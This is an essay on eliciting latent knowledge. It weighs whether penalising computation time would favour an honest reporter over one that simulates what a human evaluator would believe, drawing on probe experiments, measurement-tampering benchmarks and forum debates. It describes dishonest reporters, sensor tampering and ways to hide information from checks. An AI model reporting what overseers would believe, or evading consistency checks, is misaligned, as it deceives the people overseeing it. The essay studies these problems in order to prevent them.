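In a neural network, each layer computes its values from those of earlier layers, so a layer's depth roughly measures the total time penalty for computing its values. Christiano and colleagues compare their penalty to attaching a question-answering component to every layer and preferring the components at earlier layers.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an experiment close to this. They trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In one set, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

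They then trained linear probes on each layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the layer's values and uses it to classify the statement as true or false. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on those prompts could learn to track either. They tested which one the probe would follow on Bob's prompts.

In the middle layers, the probes usually kept following the correct answer, but in later layers their behaviour was less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, tested on the kind of prompts it was trained on. They required its margin above chance to be at least 95 percent of the best layer's margin. At that layer, the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in performance between Bob's contexts and Alice's.

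In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe's score is the probability that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method recovered 75 percent of that gap, reaching about 0.79. The share recovered ranged from 40 to 92 percent across sets of questions, excluding two where the gap was too small to measure reliably. A separate detector that looked for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95 on the same measure.

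This is encouraging for the idea that a model can represent the truth before it computes a misleading output. However, the final layer still contained the correct answer. A probe trained there on Bob's prompts with correct labels scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Depth changed which signal a probe tended to pick up. The models had also learned the truth first and then Bob's errors, through a small adjustment to their weights, which may be why the errors appeared late in the network. The experiment also didn't penalize computation steps. Stopping halfway through a network halves the computation, which makes a difference of one bit under Levin's rule.

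### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested the sensor side of the problem on four sets of texts. One set represents the vault in short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond object, and a protector and a robber take turns acting on it. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements to give the usual results.

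The training data has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted programs, 40 percent are real positives and 10 percent are fake ones, so a fifth of the untrusted cases with three positive measurements are false. The detector's training data includes the programs and the measurements, but no labels showing which untrusted positives are fake. The detector has to turn a model that predicts measurements into one that reports on the diamond, but ordinary training may only teach it to predict whether all three measurements will be positive.

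Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four sets but fell short of the best possible performance. The programmers wrote the tampering by hand, so the experiment doesn't show what a system would do if it searched for ways to fool the detector. Mallen and colleagues add that the models in this experiment, unlike their own, weren't trained on the truth. A failure could therefore mean that the model didn't represent the diamond's state at all.

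Later work has tried other ways to extract what a model represents. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by analysing its internal activity, though they describe the setup as a proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model represents, instead of attaching an outside probe. *MechELK* (2026) uses Mallen and colleagues' quirky models as one of its benchmarks, on language models with up to 70 billion parameters. It describes that benchmark as 1,200 factual questions, but the original has 12 sets that include arithmetic, so the two papers' scores may not be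 comparable.

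## The case that a time penalty favours honest reports

The proxies discussed so far take little computation because they use only the footage or a few simple cues. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a proxy that works out what a person would conclude from the footage. This takes far more computation than looking for a diamond-shaped patch, and perhaps more than finding the diamond among the predictor's own variables. If finding the diamond does take less computation, a time penalty would favour the object bridge, the opposite of the conclusion for shallow proxies.

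### What a human simulator has to compute

In their test case, the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the values of a few others. Running a Bayes net forwards is easy, because one can sample the variables that depend on nothing first and then the rest in turn. Inference, which goes backwards from an observation to its causes, can take an extremely long time because there may be a huge number of possible causes to compare.

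The predictor already does inference in its own net to predict the footage. The object bridge, or *direct translator*, converts the results into values for the variables in the person's net, such as the diamond's location, to give the answer a person should believe. The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the planned actions, and does its own inference in the person's net to give the answer a person would believe after watching the footage.

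How much inference the simulator needs depends on the labels. Suppose a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera, and a trusted operator stages thefts and labels them. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A bridge that imitates this observer gets the episode wrong, while one that checks all 100 vulnerabilities gets it right. The serious rival to honest reporting is therefore a simulator that does as much inference in the person's net as it can.

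### Penalising length, then time

The exchange begins with a penalty on length, which fails if the predictor is so large that translating from it takes a longer program than imitating a person. The Game of Life example from the vault report shows how this could happen. An object bridge has to store each familiar object as a pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. A human simulator only has to store how the object behaves, such as moving diagonally by one square per step, and this description grows more slowly. The comparison assumes that the pattern has no short description, which might be true of a person or a house but is a poor assumption for a diamond, whose atoms form a repeating lattice.

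Christiano and colleagues then consider a time penalty, hoping that looking up an answer is quicker than inferring it. At first the same counterexample seems to apply. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, almost any question may require looking at many of them. At one step per variable, looking at all of them takes 10¹³ steps, while the person's net doesn't grow with the predictor.

They reply that the simulator's work may grow too. A larger predictor recognises more of the operator's tricks, so the object bridge gets more staged thefts right. To fit the labels equally well, the simulator has to detect the same tricks by doing more inference in the person's net. The object bridge can reuse inference the predictor has already done, which may save more computation as predictors get larger.

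As an invented example of how fast it could increase, suppose that checking the footage and actions for signs of one possible attack takes 10¹¹ steps, and that larger predictors detect attacks that combine several of the 100 vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerabilities per attack | Possible attacks | Human simulator's steps | Object bridge's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 100 | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| two | 4,950 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
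| three | 161,700 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ |

With three vulnerabilities per attack, the simulator takes about 1,600 times as long as the object bridge. Under a linear penalty of one bit per 10⁹ steps, the object bridge has an advantage of about 16 million bits, so it could be almost that much longer than the simulator and still win. Under Levin's penalty, the advantage is only 10.7 bits. So the argument works only if the penalty is steep or the two bridges are nearly equal in length.

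### Easy training cases

The next counterexample is that the training cases may be too easy. If exact inference in the person's net were possible, the simulator's running time would again be constant, and a large enough predictor would make the object bridge slower than the simulator. Exact inference is impossible in general, because the world contains problems such as encrypted messages that nobody can decrypt without the key. But the simulator only has to get the training episodes right, and those might not include such problems.

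Adding encrypted messages to the training data wouldn't necessarily help. If the predictor can't decrypt a message either, it has no answer for the object bridge to read, and both bridges fail. The useful episodes are hard to work out in the person's net, but the predictor has solved them anyway. The engineers also have to know the right answers to label these episodes.

Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less discouraging than their earlier ones because they can't rule out that a cleverly designed dataset would give the object bridge a large enough speed advantage. They suggest using episodes that require as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They have no general method for producing such episodes and would rely on highly skilled people to invent them.

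It seems reasonable to leave the question there, although the missing recipe is most of the problem. A theft that takes a simulator 10¹⁶ steps to detect is probably also hard for people to plan, stage and label.

### Why time might help more than length

If the object bridge can reuse the predictor's results, its program should be shorter as well as faster. In a discussion of the report, Christiano said that the saving in length has a fixed limit, which is the length of the person's model. The saving in time can be as large as all the computation that inference in the person's model would take, which increases as computers get faster.

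A further question concerned the people whom the simulator imitates, who are supposed to have help from AI assistants and to learn as much as the available computing power allows. As the predictor gets larger, these people should know more, so a program that imitates them should get longer too. Christiano agreed that something like this applies to program length, but gave two reasons for expecting more from a time penalty.

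One difference is that there is probably a limit to the complexity of the best understanding people can reach by doing science, whereas engineers could plausibly keep making inference problems harder. The other concerns the assistants. If they share most of their parameters with the predictor, as he expects, they add little complexity that the predictor lacks. But the engineers can use an enormous amount of computation to label each episode, because they may need relatively few high-quality labels to rule out the bad bridges. He described these as differences of degree and said he didn't hold strong views about them.

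In its report on the prize contest, ARC also allows that the simulator of well-assisted people could be too slow or too complex to win, or could even answer every question correctly. But someone would still have to explain why it is so complex and how to ensure that the complexity matters for predicting the training labels.

### Checking answers against one another

Consistency checks may force dishonest bridges to do extra computation. So far, a simulator has only had to give a convincing answer about one episode at a time. If the engineers compare its answers across many episodes, they may find patterns that no single answer reveals. For example, two plans might have nearly the same actions and footage, but a person can see the tampering in only one of them. A bridge that reports tampering only in that one is probably simulating a person.

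Christiano and colleagues give a more precise example. A robber intends to steal the diamond, and the vault's system has a 1 percent chance of stopping the theft. The plans repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it gives tampering a probability of 49 percent. A person notices the memory access but doesn't understand its importance, and gives tampering a probability of 1 percent. The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50 percent chance of looking safe, while the person would give it about 2 percent.

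| | Object bridge | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Chance of both, if they were independent | 0.5% | about 6% |
| Chance of both, according to the bridge | 0.5% | less than 1% |

The simulator uses the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time, then explains that outcome as a person would. A person would consider tampering and a failed theft equally likely explanations, so the simulator assigns each a probability of about 25 percent. It rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. Its answers about the two are therefore strongly negatively correlated because of how people infer causes, rather than because of anything in the vault. Penalising this correlation gives the object bridge an advantage.

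A dishonest bridge could adjust its answers to remove the correlation, but it would have to know whether the person's model overestimates or underestimates how often the diamond will look safe after a given action. The straightforward way to find out is to run the predictor on many episodes with that action, which would be very slow for a large predictor.

A dishonest bridge may have a shortcut. Suppose the person's net has N variables, the predictor's has 10¹² × N, and a model of intermediate quality has 2N. If running time is proportional to size, a billion runs of the intermediate model take only a five-hundredth as long as one run of the predictor. The bridge could use the intermediate model to find the person's errors quickly. But that model has errors of its own, and checks that involve them would still expose the bridge. The engineers then have to decide how large a penalty, in bits,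 to give each failed check. If the penalty is too low, the dishonest bridge fails some checks but still wins on speed and length.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest way to pass the checks always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, but it may not be quick. They compare the checks to questioning two witnesses who can't communicate. A single witness only needs a consistent story, while two have to give compatible answers without knowing what the other was asked. Complexity theory has corresponding results in which this is much harder. A bridge is in a similar position when it answers about one episode without knowing which other episodes the engineers will compare it with.

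The checks could also penalise an honest bridge more than a dishonest one. People's models contain systematic errors, so an honest bridge will sometimes contradict what people expect, while a dishonest one can adjust its answers to look more consistent than true answers would. The report leaves open whether this makes the approach unworkable.

### Attempts to make honesty useful

Several entries in ARC's contest tried to give the honest bridge a computational advantage in other ways. One common proposal was to reward a reporter if its answers help a second AI system with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers contain information about that state in a form that is easy to use. A second system with limited computing power may be unable to decode answers that use the state only as a source of random choices.

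A reporter could still hide the information in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions that people can't check. Short, fixed answers and consistency checks make this much harder to compute. But the checks may barely constrain answers about some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and a reporter could use those answers as a code. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only in such cases.

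Another proposal was to let the predictor hand over part of its work to a system that does inference in the person's model. If the predictor gives that system a truthful description of the situation, the system may save it some computation. A human simulator's description saves nothing, because the predictor must do the same inference to produce it. ARC's counterexample is a false description that saves even more computation but doesn't reveal where the diamond is. The predictor could describe a room with a computer in the corner whose output determines what happens next, and the other system would then run whatever calculation the predictor needs.

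### Cheaper than every alternative

Evan Hubinger accepts that reuse could make the object bridge faster than the human simulator, but argues that this isn't enough. The object bridge also has to trade program length for computation time better than every other bridge that fits the labels, so each extra bit in its program has to save enough computation to justify including it. Christiano and colleagues also state this condition, but Hubinger thinks it is where the argument fails.

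In the camera example, suppose the operator's staged thefts always combine three vulnerabilities drawn from the same eight of the 100. A trimmed simulator can store which eight they are, using about 38 extra bits, and check only the 56 possible combinations of three. It takes 5.6 × 10¹² steps, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for the full simulator and 10¹³ for the object bridge. Under the linear penalty, the trimmed simulator's time penalty is 4,400 bits smaller than the object bridge's, so the object bridge can lose even though it is about 1,600 times faster than the full simulator.

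The engineers could prevent this shortcut by having the operator draw vulnerabilities at random from all 100. But they would have to anticipate every other shortcut, including ones that nobody would describe as simulating a person.

Hubinger adds that the rule also needs a length penalty, to avoid selecting lookup tables. That brings back the original counterexample, in which the object bridge can be much longer than the simulator. He has found many extra terms that help the object bridge more than the simulator, but they all still need a length penalty. None of them solves the problem in the worst case, where the object bridge can be longer than the simulator by any amount.

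One such term penalises bridges that work with many different predictors. An object bridge resembles a dictionary for one predictor. For example, it might test whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would produce nonsense with a predictor that numbers its variables differently. A human simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with many predictors. But the simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor, making a few spot checks against it, and giving nonsense answers if the checks fail. This description may be very short for a predictor that applies a few laws of physics to 10¹³ particles.

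A later version of this idea measures everything in gates, so that each spot check adds as much to the simulator's score as it saves. The object bridge then gains an advantage roughly equal to the size of the part of the predictor that doesn't model people. This advantage always helps but isn't enough if the object bridge is much larger than the whole predictor.

Hubinger's objection is convincing against the claim that a time penalty alone will select the object bridge, but weaker against two more modest uses of the penalty. One, suggested by Christiano and colleagues, is to train many reporters with different balances between speed and length, and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. The engineers don't need to know the right balance in advance, as long as one of the balances they try produces an honest reporter. This works only if the training doesn't reward reporters for raising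 alarms, because otherwise some reporter would object to every plan.

The other use could work even if the fastest bridge isn't honest, as long as it contains an object bridge alongside shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. The authors hope that people with AI assistance could learn to play the same game of answering quickly, in a form that keeps these parts separate, and then discard the shortcuts. They see a less than 50 percent chance of improving the penalties enough to produce such bridges.

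### Three bridges in order of cost

The simple sensor bridge from the earlier examples, which checks only whether the picture shows a diamond, is 210 bits long and takes 10⁷ steps. The table compares how many steps each bridge adds to those the predictor already takes, assuming the object bridge takes one step per variable in the predictor.

| Case | Simple sensor bridge | Human simulator | Object bridge | Order, fastest first |
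|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small predictor (10⁹ variables), easy episodes | 10⁷ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | sensor, object, simulator |
| Large predictor (10¹³ variables), easy episodes | 10⁷ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | sensor, simulator, object |
| Large predictor (10¹³ variables), hard episodes | 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ | sensor, object, simulator |

The simple sensor bridge is the fastest in every row. The cases for and against time penalties can therefore both be right, because they rest on comparing the object bridge with different alternatives. In the last row, a time penalty favours the object bridge over the human simulator, but the simple sensor bridge over both. In the middle row, it favours both proxies over the object bridge.

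Whether the penalty helps overall depends on which proxies the labels have already ruled out. If the camera works in every labelled episode, the simple sensor bridge fits the labels perfectly, and it doesn't matter that the human simulator is slow. If the data contain enough varied and correctly labelled thefts to rule out the simple sensor bridge and its patched versions, the human simulator may be the main remaining alternative to the object bridge. A time penalty then helps the object bridge, provided the thefts are hard to detect by inference in the person's net.

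If the penalty uses average running time and the simulator can detect easy episodes, only about six episodes in 10,000 need to be hard for the simulator's average to exceed the object bridge's. A much larger share may need to be hard to rule out the faster proxies.

However, a time penalty steep enough to defeat the human simulator also favours the simple sensor bridge over the object bridge. Suppose the object bridge for the large predictor is a million bits long and the human simulator is 100,000. Levin's penalty gives the object bridge an advantage of only 10.7 bits for its speed, so the simulator wins easily. A linear penalty of one bit per 10⁹ steps adds about 16 million bits to the simulator's score and only 10,000 to the object bridge's, so the object bridge beats the simulator. But the sensor bridge then leads the object bridge by about 1.01 million bits. If each wrong answer adds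 6.6 bits to the sensor bridge's score, it takes about 152,000 misleading episodes to close that gap. Nearly all of the gap comes from length, and a steeper time penalty would widen it.

Given the first row of the table, the engineers could start with a small predictor, for which the object bridge may be both shorter and faster than the simulator. They could then adapt the bridge as they enlarge the predictor in small steps, penalising only the *change* to the bridge. Switching from an object bridge to a simulator always takes at least a fixed amount of new code, so small adaptations of the honest object bridge might always incur a smaller penalty. Some contest entries proposed this approach, which resembles the view that a system trained early to be honest will stay honest.

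ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracks individual cells might also start to track whole gliders. The predictor could phase in the new method by giving it a small weight at first, but the bridge needs a complete translation for the method as soon as it has any weight. If simulating a person takes less code than this translation, the change that adds the least code is to keep the honest bridge for the old method and add a simulator for the new one.

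### The exchange since 2022

Two papers from 2026 revisit the difference between reporting the truth and reporting what an evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a time penalty, because it applies only to methods that treat equally capable agents alike.

Their model also assumes that every agent makes the best possible use of its world model. They mention that one agent might understand a situation better because it has more computing power, but set this aside. With unlimited inference, a human simulator can keep up easily, and the advantage from reuse disappears. The theorem therefore leaves open whether penalising running time would help.

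*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model on a range of evaluators, from weak to strong, and tells the model how good the oversight is in each case. After training, users ask for the answers that would suit an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model has learned how answers should change as the evaluator improves and can extend the pattern to that case.

ARC's contest received similar proposals, in which each label comes with a number n for the quality of its evaluator. Without n, a bridge could learn to simulate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the data, and if that is simpler and faster than translation, training would not favour the object bridge. Including n rules this out, because the bridge also has to reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes. But the simplest way to do that may be to model the process that produced the labels. Such a model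 has no sensible answer for a value of n that no real evaluator could have had, and it might treat that value as a typing error.

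## Whether valued concepts are costly, and from which starting point

The objection to time penalties begins with the premise that any exact bridge takes many steps unless its program is very long. In the vault example, the object bridge takes 10¹³ steps only by assumption. The actual number of steps depends on what people care about and on what the world model has already computed.

### Starting from particles or from solid objects

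Suppose the predictor represents the room at several levels. The lowest consists of particles. Above it are a million small blocks, each with a material and a temperature, and above those is a list of 100 solid objects, each with a kind and a position. The table shows how many steps a bridge adds if it searches for the diamond at each level. The numbers are again invented.

| What the bridge reads | Steps | Levin's charge | One bit per 10⁹ steps |
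|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 10²² | 73.1 bits | 10¹³ bits |
| Blocks of material | 10⁶ | 19.9 bits | 0.001 bits |
| List of solid objects | 100 | 6.6 bits | almost nothing |
| Predicted picture | 10⁷ | 23.3 bits | 0.01 bits |

Finding the diamond takes far longer than finding a diamond-shaped patch in the picture if the search starts from particles. It takes less time than finding the patch if the search starts from either of the higher levels, so a time penalty then favours the object bridge.

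This remains true if the penalty also counts the predictor's computation time, provided the predictor uses the list of objects to compute the picture. Both bridges' penalties then include the time to compute the list, and the sensor bridge's penalty also includes the time to compute the picture. But if the predictor computes the pixels directly from the particles, without computing the list, an object bridge has to build the list.

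Building higher levels is useful to a predictor that lacks the computing power to simulate the lowest one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that an observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell in the Game of Life, while an observer with less does better to learn which kinds of objects emerge and how they move. So the enormous predictors that make object bridges slow may also have the least need for a variable that stands for a diamond.

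Very small compute budgets don't help either. In one of the paper's experiments, language models were trained on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and models with enough compute learned more structure from that order. At small budgets the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface statistics. A weak vault predictor might similarly learn that each minute of footage resembles the last, without learning any variable for solid objects.

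It also depends on the process. The same paper trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps of three cellular automata, each with a very short rule. The models mastered rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. So we can't tell whether useful intermediate objects exist just from knowing that the laws of physics are short. A furnished room is presumably more like rule 54, but the paper measures how many bits of structure a model learns, not whether any of those bits represent a particular object.

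Wentworth and Lorell give a reason for optimism. People can talk to one another, and neural networks seem to contain many representations that people can interpret, so different minds often arrive at similar concepts. However, a predictor trained on footage benefits only from distinctions that affect the footage. If a glass copy looks the same on camera, "shiny stone on the pedestal" predicts the footage as well as "diamond on the pedestal", and the predictor may learn only the first concept. Training episodes in which somebody scratches a window with the stone would make the second useful for prediction.

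A predictor could also model solid objects on most nights and switch to particles when a tool cuts or burns something. A bridge that reads the particles whenever the predictor switches, in one episode out of a thousand, still averages about 10¹⁹ steps, so Levin's time penalty falls only from 73 bits to 63. A bridge that reads only the list of objects avoids this penalty but may miss the rare thefts that the list doesn't describe.

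### What people can perceive and affect

Even if a model has no level of solid objects, people may rarely value things that are hard to find. The 2025 forum post *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* argues that people by default care only about variables they could in principle easily understand or affect. Its reasons are that nobody could have formed a preference about something too hard to perceive or influence, and that new values grow out of similar, older ones. The post counts a variable as easy to understand if it has few parts and changes continuously, smoothly and slowly, and as easy to affect if simple actions change it.

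The post ranks five things connected with diamonds by how likely people are to care about them. Images of diamonds and the clouds of atoms that we call diamonds come first. Individual atoms, which are too small to handle, come next, followed by the photons that bounce off a diamond, which are too fast. Quantum entanglements between the diamond's atoms and other objects come last.

This supports the view that valued concepts lie close to the higher levels of a model. But the ranking puts the diamond and its image together at the top, and the vault's owner needs a bridge that distinguishes them. The post's video game example has the same problem. To get infinite lives, a player can search the computer's memory for a number that falls whenever the character loses a life and rises whenever it gains one. After several rounds of filtering, at least two variables often remain, one for the actual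 number of lives and one for the number on the screen, and the player can't use ease of understanding to decide which to change.

The post's remedy is to restrict how the system acts. A robot can pile up stones in front of cameras with simple movements, while faking the video requires manipulating variables that are harder to understand. A robot limited to variables that are easy to understand would therefore have to move real stones.

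One commenter objected that technology changes what is easy. Starting from nothing, an agent could probably learn to manipulate people before it could rebuild the supply chain for pink paint. Once holograms are common, it might use one to make a car look pink instead of painting it. The author replied that paint may need more resources than manipulation and still be easier to understand. In the author's view, an AI system should avoid technologies that are as hard to understand as manipulation, or at least shield people from their effects.

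The same commenter pointed out that "simple" depends on the language used to describe the world, so something simple for the AI could be complicated for a person. The author answered that people and the AI share many scales of complexity, and that the builders can choose any of them. This may be possible, but an ordinary time penalty counts the steps of whatever machine runs the bridge rather than using a human scale.

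Other commenters doubted the principle itself, arguing that people pursued delicious food for millennia without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain, and that part of the point of friendship is that a friend can always surprise you. The author replied that people only need to understand how a thing normally behaves, not what causes that behaviour. A player could want a game's random number generator left alone without being able to predict its output, and people can care about their friends in a similar way. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't reduce the computation the bridge needs, because finding a friend in the model and checking that she remains herself is harder than wanting her to.

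The post also concedes that some judgements, such as whether a film is good or a being is conscious, depend on brain processes that nobody understands. Its author thinks a system with limited tasks could avoid harming people without making such judgements.

A concept can also be easy for people to apply but slow for a bridge to compute. When someone recognises a diamond at a glance, their brain turns light into a judgement in less than a second. This puts an upper bound on the computation needed to judge by appearances, but not on what is needed to find a diamond among particles. If anything, the speed of such judgements is a reason to expect fast proxies.

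### What the predictor knows

An object bridge only has to report the predictor's knowledge, so how much computation it needs depends on what counts as knowledge. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes three levels of knowledge.

On the broadest definition, the predictor knows everything that anyone could infer from a full record of its computation. If it represents how a row of dominoes is arranged, it also counts as knowing how they will fall, even if it never worked that out. A bridge might then need an unlimited amount of extra computation.

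Demski's intermediate level counts only what a fairly short and fast program could extract from the record. The program outputs two bits: whether it can decide the question, and if so, the answer. If K is its length and T its running time, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the answer in a given situation when

K + log T < L

and the program reports that it can decide. Whenever it does so, it has to be right. A program that is right 95 percent of the time doesn't count at all.

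The narrowest level also requires the predictor to know that it knows. Someone who believes water is made of tiny demons, but whose predictions all agree with chemistry, has usable knowledge of chemistry without being aware of it. Demski has no formal definition of this level. He hopes it could limit how hard it is to find a bridge, whereas L-knowledge only limits how hard it is to run one.

The left side of the condition is Levin's measure, and L is a cut-off. Demski wants the cut-off to exclude knowledge that is too hard to use, so that a readable book about a fast sorting method counts as knowledge of the method but an encrypted copy doesn't. This is difficult because the logarithm gives long running times little weight. For the bridge that reads the guard's encrypted orders by trying every key, K + log₂ T is only 638. With L at 650, the predictor therefore counts as knowing a text that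 nobody could decrypt before the stars burn out. Yet it doesn't count as knowing where the diamond is if the shortest suitable bridge has 1,000 bits and runs in a millionth of a second. A separate limit on T would fix this, but someone would have to choose that limit.

Demski worried that if the correct translation can be arbitrarily hard to compute, nobody can solve the vault problem in the worst case. Paul Christiano replied that the translation may become arbitrarily complex as the predictor grows, but perhaps not relative to the predictor. For instance, it might always have 0.1 percent of the predictor's complexity. He counts a predictor as knowing a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact in order to predict better. The translation then shouldn't need to be much more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus some additional complexity for the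 person's own concepts.

Even a bound of this kind does not settle which bridge wins. In the vault example, the predictor takes 2 × 10¹³ steps to reach minute 20. The object bridge is 10 bits shorter than the sensor bridge, which takes 10⁷ steps. Counting only the bridges' own steps, the object bridge wins if it takes fewer than about 10¹⁰, or 0.05 percent of the predictor's steps. This threshold happens to be nearly the same under Levin's charge and under a linear charge of one bit per 10⁹ steps. If the object bridge takes 0.1 percent of the predictor's steps, it loses by one bit under Levin's charge and by 10 under the linear one. One or two misleading episodes with correct labels would reverse either result, whereas the original object bridge needed 1,507 under the linear charge. A good bound would therefore make the objection much easier to overcome, but would not remove it.

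A later post that builds on Demski's definition disputes the bound. The predictor might represent the diamond's location and the vault's boundaries without representing whether the diamond is inside the vault. A bridge has to calculate that itself, and there is no limit to how complex such further questions can become. The post also argues that Christiano's definition excludes the most important cases. Once the predictor expects a screen in front of the lens, nothing behind the screen affects the footage, so it has no reason to keep track of the diamond. (It would have one if the screen might fall down later.)

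The same post also gives a weaker bound. A question is divided into simpler ones until the predictor's stored variables answer them all. The summed lengths and running times of the programs then limit the program length and running time needed for the original question. This never gives a limit for all possible questions, but it does for any finite list. The vault's owner has only a few questions, so the weaker bound may be enough in practice. But it isn't a bound relative to a sensor bridge, and the time penalty depends on that comparison.

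### Minds that nobody can decrypt

A model's state can fully determine a fact that no feasible program can recover. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher who posts as jessicata, gives an extreme example in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025). Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result. If the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can work out in a reasonable time what the program computed.

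The argument assumes that a digital emulation of a brain can be conscious. In its example, a company runs emulated workers in encrypted form and decrypts their reports afterwards. Since the reports are the same as those of unencrypted workers, jessicata finds it implausible that encryption removes the workers' experience, at least while the key is nearby. Moving the key away a centimetre at a time shouldn't remove it either, and neither should destroying the key once it is a light-year away, because an event there can't affect the computer until much later. An encrypted mind could therefore have beliefs and experiences even if no key exists anywhere.

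Physics would then determine what the mind experiences, but no feasible computation could derive it from the physical state. jessicata sees three possibilities:

- even complete knowledge of reality doesn't make the mind's contents feasible to compute;
- reality has more computing power than physics does;
- reality contains information that a physical description leaves out.

jessicata finds the first the least intuitive and leans towards one of the other two, with some hesitation. For the choice of a bridge it makes no difference, because engineers have to use ordinary computers in any case. "Is this person suffering?" would have a true answer, but the engineers would have no bridge they could run.

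In the comments, J Bostock preferred the first possibility and saw no reason why someone who knew a brain's physical state should be able to compute its contents efficiently. He also suggested that encryption merely redescribes the same process, so finding the right high-level model might not be much harder than usual. Another commenter replied that an observer without the key couldn't see the mind's surroundings, or even notice that it was in a similar state at two different times.

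A commenter on *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The physical state determines how a rainbow looks to an observer, even if nobody can efficiently reconstruct that appearance, and this doesn't mean that rainbows go beyond physics. jessicata replied that the rainbow's appearance may not be that hard to reconstruct. Turbulence, for instance, is hard to predict, but one can more or less read its present large-scale state from the particles.

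This matters more for the vault than the metaphysics does. Most everyday concepts are about the present, and a program given a complete state may find them in little more time than it takes to read that state. The huge running times in the earlier examples came from long simulations, reconstructed histories and deliberate concealment. The example of encrypted minds is an argument that premise 1 can be true of something very important, but it doesn't show that the premise is true of diamonds.

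The problem doesn't depend on consciousness either. Adele Lopez pointed out that a simulated robot that draws conclusions from its sensors raises the same difficulty. Some would reject the case entirely. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020), for example, starts from a simplified version of the same encryption and concludes that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular person.

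Encryption may also leave part of a computation visible. According to a comment in *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted*, whoever runs the computation must have the program and the public key, which permits some analysis. So an agent might recognise a brain emulation without being able to tell how the person feels. It could even run a bridge inside the encryption, but the result would also be encrypted.

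### Approximating, abstaining or using a proxy

An agent that doesn't have time to compute an exact answer can sometimes get an approximate one with a known margin of error. Suppose the owner wants to know what share of the atoms in a stone are carbon. Checking a million atoms at random, instead of all 10²², gives the share to within about 0.1 percentage points 95 percent of the time. This holds however the atoms are arranged, provided nobody can predict which ones the agent will check. A sensor bridge might also be right in 99.9 percent of labelled episodes, but that figure describes only those episodes, and a plan that tampers with the camera can make the bridge wrong every time.

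For other concepts, the best available approximation is a probability. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that an observer with limited computing power can't predict a chaotic system's exact state far ahead, but may still learn how often each kind of state occurs. An agent might similarly estimate a 10 percent chance that a crack in the pedestal will make the diamond fall this year, without computing whether it will.

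Encryption can rule out even that. A secure pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program without the seed can distinguish from coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. The same paper proves that expanding k bits into n adds nearly n − k bits of apparent randomness for an observer with limited time. For a 128-bit seed and a million bits of output, that is almost the whole string. A bridge that works on such data for a day will therefore do hardly better than one that guesses immediately.

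In that case the agent should abstain, as Demski's two-bit programs can. The scoring rule from the vault already allows for this, because an answer of "50 percent" adds exactly one bit per label whatever the truth is, while a confident wrong answer adds about 6.6. Suppose an abstaining bridge is 100 bits longer than the sensor bridge, equally fast, and answers "50 percent" whenever the camera might be misleading. It overtakes the sensor bridge after 18 correctly labelled misleading episodes, or 20 if it also abstains needlessly in 10 ordinary episodes. The engineers then need only a bridge that recognises when the picture is unreliable, rather than an exact one.

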